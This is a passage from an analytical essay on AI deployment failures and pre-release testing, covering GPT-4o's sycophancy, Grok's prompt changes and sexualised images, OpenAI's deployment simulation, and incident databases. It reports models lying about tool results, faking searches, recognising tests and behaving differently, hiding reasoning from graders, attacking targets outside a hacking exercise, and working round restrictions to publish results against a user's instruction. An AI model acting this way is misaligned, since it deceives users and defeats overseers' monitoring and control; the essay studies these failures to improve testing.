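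OpenAI's promise to let testers' doubts block a launch is much harder for outsiders to check, because the public will usually never see a model that the company holds back.

### When users wanted the old model back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users were upset. *The GPT-4o Shock*, a 2025 study of their reactions, quotes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning" and missed a model that had felt like "a friend of my heart". Others complained that the new model reasoned badly or contradicted itself. According to *What Can We Learn From the Messy ChatGPT-5 Rollout?* (Navarre, 2025), Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users.

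OpenAI then made GPT-5 friendlier. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's assurance that touches such as "Good question" were "not flattery" and that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. The user who started the thread complained that "Great question!" was now appearing in answers where it had not before. In October, Altman announced a version of ChatGPT that could behave more like what people had liked about GPT-4o, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). The Decoder reported that Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition that month and that the company aimed for 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

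Treating everyone who protested as a victim of flattery would be unfair, because a model can be warm without being dishonest, and some people had built their work around GPT-4o. Still, the protest put OpenAI in much the same position as the A/B test had in April. Users were clearly telling it what they liked, and it had to judge separately whether that would be good for them. This time it at least had a measure of sycophancy to weigh against their preferences.

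### Four explanations for Grok

Grok publicly answers questions on X (formerly Twitter) when users mention its account in a post. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes its main failures up to July 2025. The image scandal followed that winter.

| Date | What Grok did | Explanation from xAI or Musk | Announced change |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Followed an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | An employee hired from OpenAI had changed the system prompt | Removed the instruction |
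| May 2025 | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other subjects | Someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt | Published prompts, stricter review, round-the-clock monitoring |
| July 2025 | Praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" | An update had brought back old instructions | Removed them, rebuilt the system and published the new prompt |
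| January 2026 | Altered photographs to undress real people, including children | "Lapses in safeguards"; Musk also mentioned "adversarial hacking" | Limited image-making on X to paying users, then blocked some edits |

In May someone asked Grok about a picture of a dog and received a long reply about the killing of white South African farmers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI blamed a change made to the prompt early on 14 May. DeepLearning.AI's *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* reports that the company did not name the person responsible or disclose exactly how they had changed the model. X also appears to have deleted the replies, which left outsiders less evidence to examine.

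Publishing the prompts was useful. Over the 4 July weekend xAI added an instruction that Grok should not shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, and The Verge reported the change on 7 July, a day before Grok began praising Hitler. But the prompt is only one way of controlling a chatbot. In tests in April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin answered "Good point" when someone asked for openness about the company's other methods.

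xAI's explanation of the July failure was its most detailed. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the surrounding software brought old instructions back into use. Staff noticed the offensive replies the next morning, and the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. Engineers then ran ablations, experiments in which they remove one part at a time to see which part causes the behaviour. They traced it to three instructions: to speak bluntly without fear of offending people, to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to be as engaging as a human. Together these led Grok to echo hateful posts.

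xAI gave better evidence of a cause than OpenAI did for GPT-4o, because it reported experiments on the suspected factors, but it did not publish the results. The "politically incorrect" instruction had appeared only days earlier, and xAI did not explain whether it had made things worse. Musk's first explanation was that Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please. The monitoring promised in May may have helped staff notice the problem, but it did not prevent hours of public antisemitism.

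### Millions of images

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to alter photographs of women and children, for example by putting them in bikinis. Interest grew sharply on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

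Because Grok posted its images publicly, outsiders could estimate how common sexualised images were, when usually they can only collect bad examples. The New York Times analysed 525,000 images with two AI models, checked some of the results by hand and estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the sexualised share at 65% in a random sample of 20,000 images, but it also counted men and children. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of the more than 20,000 images it examined. The estimates differ at least partly because they use different definitions, but all three are above 40%.

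The number of images of children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging people's ages could add to the uncertainty.

xAI called what had happened an "isolated" lapse, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). That word does not fit millions of images. Nor does hacking seem a good explanation, since simple requests were enough and the owner had advertised the feature himself. On 6 January X's head of product announced that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, without mentioning the images. As with HH, a company that looked only at usage would have concluded that things were going well.

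X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying users on 8 January, and Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported a broader block the following week. The account then mostly ignored requests for images of people in bikinis, although it still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's app or website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

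Reporters soon tested the repair. In Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine journalists gave Grok a series of prompts and found that it still sometimes produced such images after they had warned that the people shown did not consent. It even edited photographs that the journalists had described as showing abuse victims, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that a WIRED investigation had found explicit fakes still on the platform. This is weaker evidence that the repair had failed, because an image can stay online long after a company stops anyone from making new ones. A British member of parliament, Jess Asato, was not satisfied either. In July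 she asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making...*

### One failure or several?

The February and May episodes look like the same failure. In each, according to xAI, an employee changed the system prompt without proper approval. Removing the bad instruction in February did not prevent someone from adding another, and xAI announced a stricter review process only after the May change.

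If xAI's account is right, the July failure had a different technical cause, because a software update brought back the bad instructions. A rule requiring employees to get approval for new prompts would not necessarily have caught that. A short test of the finished system on a few hundred real posts, including hateful ones, might have caught it and the two earlier faults. The image scandal was different again, since Grok was doing what users plainly asked for, with a feature Musk had promoted.

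These were therefore at least three technical failures, but they probably had a common cause, which was that xAI checked too little before making changes for everyone. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents which suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of users. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the dangers of their services, but X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports under the Act. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the companies deliberately removed Grok's safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Deleting the three bad instructions from July would not have fixed any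 of these problems.

OpenAI's failure also had causes at more than one level. The model flattered people because of its reward signals, and OpenAI released it because the company habitually trusted usage figures over testers. Fixing the reward signals would not stop OpenAI from releasing the next model with a different fault that users happened to enjoy.

### What makes a post-mortem useful

Willison thought OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin", but compared the longer one to a good post-mortem of a service outage. Its most useful part was the description of each check and what it had shown, including the warning that managers overruled. A rival that read it could ask whether its own A/B tests would reward flattery. xAI's July statement was more precise about the faulty instructions but did not describe what tests, if any, the update had passed. A rival would learn from it which three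 sentences to avoid, but little about how to catch other faulty instructions.

Readers also need enough evidence to judge the proposed cause. For Grok, xAI could have reported how many of a thousand replies to the same posts were hateful with and without each instruction. For GPT-4o, OpenAI could have made the same comparison by counting flattering replies from models trained with and without the thumbs-up signal. Neither company would have needed to release private conversations.

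Outsiders could check more if they had access to the failed model. OpenAI lets developers use fixed, dated copies of some models, but *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* notes that the latest such copy of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, five months before the flattering update. Researchers studying the flattering version have to rely on saved conversations and OpenAI's description. Letting a few researchers use a model whose main fault is flattery poses little danger, though a model that produces abusive images of children would need much tighter control.

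Specific promises are easier to check. OpenAI committed to testing for sycophancy and published figures three months later. The figures have weaknesses, but critics can identify and debate them. xAI promised a stricter review but gave outsiders no way to find out whether it had happened, and the next failure was the first public sign of how much the review had achieved.

Even a frank company has reasons to leave things out. OpenAI wrote that trial users had liked the update, but journalists reported how much return visits had counted in the decision. An investigator with legal powers can ask for the documents. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, wrote to X on 5 January 2026 and received an answer by 9 January, but refused a member of the public's request to see that answer. On 12 January, Ofcom opened a formal investigation, partly to find out "what went wrong", as its announcement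 put it. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open in mid-October, with no findings on the images. Ofcom had gathered extensive information by then, but other companies could not yet use it to avoid the same mistake.

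## Tests with simulated and limited use before full release

xAI might have caught several of Grok's faults by trying the finished system on a few hundred real posts before each change. OpenAI has developed a much larger test along these lines. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method called deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model answers real past conversations so that its maker can predict how it will behave after release. To the extent that the predictions are right, a company can find faults without exposing anyone to them.

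Williams and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to avoid three weaknesses of ordinary tests. Testers mostly write questions about faults they have already thought of. They also prefer difficult or hostile questions, so the share of bad answers in a test is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will get one. And models can often distinguish tests from real use (evaluation awareness), so they may behave better in tests than with real users.

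### Replaying old conversations

Suppose the public is using GPT-5.2 and OpenAI wants to know how a later model, GPT-5.4, will behave. The method has five steps.

1. Staff take a random sample of recent conversations with GPT-5.2. They cut each one off after a message from the user and discard everything that followed, including GPT-5.2's reply.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
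4. Staff add anything important to their list of faults, fix the instructions that another model will follow when it grades the replies, and count how often each fault occurs. If 20 replies in 100,000 contain a fault, they predict that users will meet it at the same rate.
5. After the release, staff use the same grader on real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compare the results with their predictions.

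Replaying past conversations gives a release a definite prediction that real use can contradict, which most releases lack. The method still requires public use, because OpenAI can replay only conversations that people have already had. A company launching its first chatbot has none. Microsoft had millions from XiaoIce, but they would have been a poor guide to what people on Twitter would say to Tay.

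Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so its predictions may not hold for those.

The team tracked 20 categories of fault. Eleven are kinds of forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violence. The other nine include lying about what a tool returned and claiming to have finished an unfinished task. The list doesn't include general flattery, the fault that made OpenAI withdraw its GPT-4o update, but it does include two related faults, reinforcing delusions and encouraging emotional reliance.

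### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

The team publicly registered three hypotheses before looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved in real use. It expected simulation to predict how common faults would be more accurately than the simplest forecast, that every fault would stay as common as it was with the previous model. It also expected simulation to be more accurate than OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts from conversations in which earlier models had gone wrong. Finally, it expected no new kind of misaligned behaviour to occur in more than about 3 replies in 100,000.

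The team scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real result. If a forecast gives a fault the probability *p*, and the fault occurs in *K* of *N* replies, the score is −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)], and a lower score is better. Simulation came closer than the assumption that nothing changes for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse.

A few of the forecasts help to explain why. The figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

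| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicated was not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Using simulation, OpenAI forecast the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly, while an assumption of no change would have missed it. But OpenAI also forecast large falls in two faults that became more common. One was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This was 21 times as common as predicted. Without that category, the simulation forecasts would have been about as accurate as assuming no change.

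Simulation did better on faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predicting the new rate more accurately than the no-change forecast for 8 of 11. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) emphasises these faults because they matter most to release decisions. That is reasonable, but nobody knows before a release which faults will change, so a company can't use the method only where it works best.

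A company may care less about a fault's exact rate than about whether the fault will become more or less common. In 13 comparable cases with a large change, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7. The gap is encouraging but rests on few cases. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties, which predicted neither direction because no model had given a bad answer about extremism. Nine of the 13 cases came from earlier releases that the team reconstructed afterwards. For GPT-5.4 itself, simulation was right in all four cases and the difficult prompts in two. When small changes are included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

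The difficult prompts also estimated the rates less accurately than simulation, which came closer for six of the nine faults that both methods covered. The result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation because they corrected an error after seeing the outcomes. Their audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kinds of misbehaviour.

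The researchers report that they filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They therefore could not have fitted the new forecasts to the outcomes, but they had not made them entirely before release. They later found that they had copied one of GPT-5.2's rates wrongly, which had made their own method look better. Simulation did not convincingly beat the no-change forecast in any of the three versions of the analysis.

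### Finding the source of the errors

A forecast can go wrong because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by having GPT-5.4 answer its own real conversations again. Since the model and conversations were the same as in real use, any difference from the real rate, apart from chance, had to come from the simulated conditions. Most of the largest errors came from those conditions. If the simulation had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

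This is good news for OpenAI, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask. The team suspected that it had run the model through different software from ChatGPT's, and says it has since dealt with this. OpenAI puts the median error across all forecasts at a factor of 1.5, so if a fault's real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. That is accurate enough to tell a rare fault from a common one, but forecasts are occasionally off by a factor of 21, which makes it hard to rely on any single one.

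OpenAI now uses simulation routinely. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it replayed conversations with GPT-5.5 and forecast, for example, that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It compared simulations of the new and old models so that a bias in the method would affect both. It did not check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the method so much that the new measurements were not comparable, but it promised to make such checks a priority. A company could avoid this problem by keeping the old grading procedure and running it once more after the release.

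### Can the model tell?

Simulation had a clearer advantage in avoiding evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify complete conversations as tests or real use. It labeled as tests at least 98.9% of conversations from every kind of ordinary test, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It recognized the ordinary tests by obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved people trying out the model's abilities or getting help with schoolwork.

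The team also looked for metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. They found it in 62–76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. The difference matters because awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, according to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026).

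Testing a model on replayed conversations partly answers Wentworth's worry about deceptive models that pass nearly every test. A model that cannot distinguish a replayed conversation from a real one cannot save its bad behaviour for real users. But it could still behave well until it met a rare opportunity that none of the replayed conversations contained. The graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception, and they will miss more if future models reveal less in that reasoning.

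### Simulating work with tools

A chatbot needs only the conversation to write its next reply. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, may read files, run programs and send requests to other computers, and the result of each action affects what it does next. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the same damage the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools' responses. In an experiment with about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, a judge saw two versions of the same task and had to pick the real one. Without extra information for the imitating model, the judge chose the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. When that model could consult the original session, a copy of the code and past responses from the tools, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost what guessing would produce.

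OpenAI later used this method to compare GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that on 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, while Sol received 73. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about use inside the company, since customers will give the model different work.

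There are reasons to doubt that Astra was only half as likely to misbehave. Its reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and under 1% in the original sessions. The gap in flagged misbehaviour remained when OpenAI left out tasks where either model had mentioned this, which is reassuring, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. OpenAI also identified misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning, where Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information, according to the same report. Some of the fall in flags could therefore reflect misbehaviour that was harder to detect. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical review on LessWrong, argues more generally that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign.

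A commenter on *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, the LessWrong version of OpenAI's announcement, says that unexpected tool errors can also make a model suspect it is being tested, and that this happens in real use too. A simulation without such errors might therefore cause less suspicion than real use, even though it would be less realistic.

Random samples of ordinary work can also miss how a model behaves in unusual situations. The UK government's AI Security Institute put Astra through very difficult simulated hacking exercises that appeared to leave internet access open by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Nothing real was at risk, and Astra often considered that the situation might be fake, so the rates may not carry over to real use.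 Still, simulation let the institute test for a suspected problem hundreds of times in a situation that few coding tasks at OpenAI would have produced.

### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private conversations, which makes it difficult for anyone else to repeat the simulation. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests a public substitute called WildChat. Researchers collected its million conversations in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to older OpenAI models if they agreed to share their chats. Sheahan and Carroll, who also work at OpenAI, had newer models write fresh final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with real use.

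Predictions from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent private conversations, but still useful. Williams and colleagues calculated that WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for the private conversations. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It even revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at about the rate real users had encountered it, although the models in those old conversations did not have this fault.

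With WildChat, errors were about 37 times as large for six faults connected with agents, such as lying about tools, as for the other faults. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader increased the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but made it much harder to detect when a model was concealing uncertainty.

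WildChat is public, so researchers can use it to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll tested 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model judging the answers. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's set of artificial tests, the two rankings were nearly identical. Sheahan and Carroll accept that their judge might favour OpenAI's models. They also suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as inventing facts, rather than the rarer, more dangerous behaviour that Petri is designed to provoke.

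An outside group still needs the company to give it access to the model before release, or it can only study a product that people are already using. It also can't check its predictions against real conversations unless the company publishes how often the predicted behaviours occur in them. OpenAI made that comparison for its own models, so nobody outside the other companies knows how well WildChat would predict the behaviour of theirs.

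### The arithmetic of rare failures

A test with too few replies can miss a fault even if it is perfectly realistic. If a share *p* of replies contains the fault, the chance that a test of *n* independent replies includes at least one faulty reply is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Rate of the fault | Chance of a case in 1,000 replies | Replies needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 35.2 in 100,000 (calculator hacking, actual) | 30% | About 8,500 |
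| 1.7 in 100,000 (calculator hacking, forecast) | 1.7% | About 176,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | About 30 million |

A test of 1,000 replies would have missed GPT-5.4's calculator hacking seven times out of ten. Finding no cases would not have shown that the fault was very rare. The real rate could still have been as high as 3 in 1,000, since even at that rate the test would have a 5% chance of finding none. That is more than eight times the rate at which GPT-5.4 did it.

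A human or automated grader also has to recognise the fault. If the grader notices only half the cases, testers need about 17,000 replies for a 95% chance of catching one. A single odd reply may look like an accident. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably identify a new kind of misbehaviour once it occurred at least ten times in the sample. At calculator hacking's real rate, testers would need about 45,000 replies for a 95% chance of getting at least ten cases.

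Users could easily overlook calculator hacking. The sum may be correct, so they have no reason to complain, and only a record of the model's browser use reveals the pretence. BlenderBot's users marked far fewer bad messages than paid reviewers did, even though they only had to press a button. Williams and colleagues' audit detected calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, but they already knew that real users had encountered it. They call this limited evidence that the audit would catch something new, since it concerns one fairly common fault.

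OpenAI does not expect its current simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in 10 million messages would probably not appear in a simulation of a million conversations, though ChatGPT's users could still encounter it often.

Testers can find some rare faults in fewer conversations by choosing ones where they expect trouble. If 1% of conversations are about medicines, and the model gives a dangerous dose in one of every thousand of those but never elsewhere, the overall rate is 1 in 100,000. A sample of 10,000 random conversations would then have only about a 10% chance of containing a case, while 10,000 conversations about medicines should contain about ten. Testers can multiply the rate they find in medicine conversations by 1% to estimate the rate across all use. Williams and colleagues propose developing this approach, but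 it works only if someone already suspects medicines.

Simulating more replies also doesn't help find faults that develop as people respond to the model. OpenAI simulates a single reply because early experiments with several did not improve its estimates. Someone who receives unusually sympathetic replies may start confiding in the model every night, but those conversations won't exist until people have used the model for some time. A company has to let some people use the model to find out about such changes.

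### GPT-2's four stages

The release of GPT-2 is the best-documented early attempt to study a model while limiting who used it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI released the model in stages because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or fill social media with abuse. In February 2019 OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters, about 8% of the size of the full model. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, came out in November.

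Between releases, OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse and thought press coverage had prompted them to. They showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI saw no direct misuse of GPT-2 on these public sites and only a few explicit plans to misuse it.

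This was fair evidence that amateurs were not rushing to misuse the model, but much weaker evidence about governments and sophisticated criminals, who have more skill and no reason to announce their plans on a public forum. Solaiman and colleagues make the same point, and add that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to countering such groups itself.

OpenAI also gave four research institutions early access to the larger versions, usually after long negotiations over a legal agreement. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports a Cornell study in which readers took GPT-2's articles to be genuine nearly as often as New York Times articles. The researchers also found that making the model larger brought diminishing returns in fooling people. That was useful to know before releasing the next size, and OpenAI could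 learn it without giving the model to everyone.

The release had no clear stopping point. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that examples of misuse would affect the timing of later stages, but they did not say how much misuse would cancel one. OpenAI also could not have withdrawn a model it had already published, because people had downloaded the files.

Other researchers disagreed about what the delay achieved. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which OpenAI belonged to, called it "a useful experiment". Vanya Cohen, who had helped recreate the full model at Brown University, thought withholding it mainly slowed work on countermeasures, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting the text they produced. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the delay wouldn't help much because others could copy GPT-2 too easily, but that it might set a useful precedent.

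Huyen seems right on both points. OpenAI learned something about its model's abilities and about people's interest in misusing it, but could not establish whether waiting had prevented any harm. Its four research partners had early access to the larger sizes, but used them only for study. Everyone else got access to each size at the same time, so OpenAI could not compare misuse with and without the delay. The lack of visible misuse might mean that the delay worked, or that the model was never very dangerous, which is closer to what Altman came to believe.

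Companies still let selected outsiders try models early. Nearly 200 partners gave OpenAI feedback on real uses of GPT-5.5 before its release, according to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

### A model that OpenAI paused

In 2026 OpenAI found serious faults in a model while only its own staff were using it. The company had built the model to work by itself for very long periods, and announced in May that the model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff saw the model do things that the company's tests had not revealed. When it ran into a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually gave up, and sometimes it found a way round. In one case it published results outside the company after its user had told it to share them only internally.

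The existing tests and safeguards mostly checked one action at a time. Over hours or days, a model could take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something its user would not have approved. Testers could have watched thousands of short tasks without seeing this, because the fault depended on how long the model worked.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that the model had been weak at remembering its instructions during long tasks, and trained it to do better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole task as it unfolds and can stop the task and alert the user. Staff then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and reported in July that it had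 seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

This is a good example of learning from limited use, because the company was watching closely, could stop at once, and told others what kind of fault to look for. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI did not say how often the misbehaviour occurred before or after the repair, and it designed the safeguards with these same incidents in mind. A stronger check would have included long tasks that the engineers had not seen while designing the repair. A few weeks without incident among a limited number of users is also weak evidence that a rare fault has been fixed.

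Limiting access did not keep all the effects inside OpenAI either. The company quickly took down the results the model had published, but outsiders had already seen and built on them, in this case with no obvious harm. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks after its escaped models attacked Hugging Face in July, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

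OpenAI was stricter with GPT-6 Astra. According to the Astra system card, the model had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and its use was then restricted for a period before more staff got access. The card also describes monitoring that alerts people who can stop the model's work. OpenAI thus came to treat internal use as a release that needs its own safety checks, as Amodei and Patel have urged.

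### What small groups cannot reveal

If 500 employees each get 20 replies a day from a model for a month, that makes 300,000 replies, which should include about a hundred cases of calculator hacking. A company may not need many people to find faults like that, but it needs many kinds of people to find faults that depend on who is using the model and why.

Employees who test a model before release mostly use it for work, know its weaknesses and can ask a colleague when something looks wrong. Few are young teenagers, and few will ask their employer's chatbot whether to stop taking their medicine. Tests with selected partners have similar limits. If one user in a thousand is having a mental health crisis, a group of 200 partners has about an 18% chance of including at least one such person, and someone testing software for a company is unlikely to mention the crisis to the model.

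Loyal users are also too gentle with a model to reveal all its faults. Meta's advertised trial of BlenderBot attracted few people who wanted to abuse it, but the launch attracted many. Partners who hope to keep their early access have some reason to understate a model's faults. Users who enjoy a model may not notice them. OpenAI's trial users, for example, liked the flattering GPT-4o. Volunteers can also differ from other people in less obvious ways, as they did in the Salk vaccine trial.

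A company can recruit testers to stand in for some of the users missing from its tests. It can pay people to act as hostile users, and include speakers of other languages and people who know little about computers. It can ask clinicians to play patients in distress, which avoids exposing real patients to an untested model, although a clinician may not respond as a patient would. In each case, someone has to think of the right people to invite.

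Testing a new version on randomly selected users covers groups that nobody thought to include. A company could give the new version to a random 1% of its users, keep a similar group on the old one, and have independent graders read 100,000 replies from each. If the graders found 11 cases of calculator hacking in the old version's replies and 35 in the new version's, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o made a random comparison like this, but the company used it to find out which version people preferred.

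Even a trial with a random 1% of users would not show what happens once everyone has the model. A few people may discover a trick that millions then copy, or students may start handing in the same wrong answer. Slow harms also take time to appear, however many people take part. If a model makes some people more isolated over a year of daily use, a two-week trial will miss it. To detect such a change, a company could keep a small random group on the old version for the rest of the year, if that version is safe enough to keep running.

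## Collections of AI incidents and duties to report them

A company that finds a fault in a trial or a simulation can fix its own model, but other companies may repeat the mistake unless they hear about it. Volunteers and researchers therefore collect reports of AI incidents, events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The European Union and several American states have passed laws that require companies to report the most serious incidents.

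### The AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database on the model of aviation, where investigators publish detailed accounts of crashes for the whole industry. He wanted engineers, product managers and risk officers to look up past failures and avoid repeating them. Anyone can submit a news report, and editors review it and group it with others about the same event. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the database held in March 2025.

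Richards and colleagues accept the critics' main complaint, which is that press reports rarely contain the technical detail developers need. A newspaper can describe what Tay posted without knowing how users got past its filters. Unlike aviation investigators, who can examine the wreckage, the database's editors have only what other people have published. Richards and colleagues mention one more detailed study, in which a researcher identified 24 sources of risk behind the first death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. But official investigators had already published detailed findings on that crash, and such findings are seldom available for AI incidents.

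In 2023 the editors began marking official responses from the companies involved, hoping they would supply the missing detail. By March 2025 they had marked 163 reports about 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues found that only five of the 163 were the kind the editors had wanted, public statements that companies made on their own initiative. These included Microsoft's apology for Tay, a statement from a firm whose security robot had run into a 16-month-old boy, and one from Google after its Gemini chatbot drew racially diverse Nazis. None of the five contained enough technical detail to help another developer.

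The other 158 recorded the reactions of people not responsible for the system, or comments that journalists and regulators had obtained from companies. Those comments often blamed somebody else. When critics accused Sports Illustrated of publishing AI-written articles under invented names, its publisher replied that another company had supplied the articles and given assurances that humans wrote them.

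### What press reports can still teach

Richards and colleagues think the database is more useful for studying how people respond to failures than for finding technical causes. In one case, fake nude images of girls circulated at a New Jersey high school. Nobody identified the software or the person who used it, but the reports describe parents organising, the police struggling without the images, and a 14-year-old student lobbying in Washington with her mother. Lawmakers then promised new laws.

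Microsoft's post about Tay called Twitter the logical place to reach a "massive group of users". Richards and colleagues object that Microsoft was using the widely accepted idea of learning from gradually wider use to justify the much more contentious idea of going straight to an enormous audience.

Their statistics are less convincing. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of the incidents with a response. Richards and colleagues conclude that having an identifiable responsible party does not make a response more likely. But only 48 incidents had a response, so the difference is between 16 incidents and the roughly 22 expected at 45%, which could be chance. Since most of the marked responses came from parents, politicians and other outsiders, the comparison is also weak evidence of how willing companies are to explain themselves.

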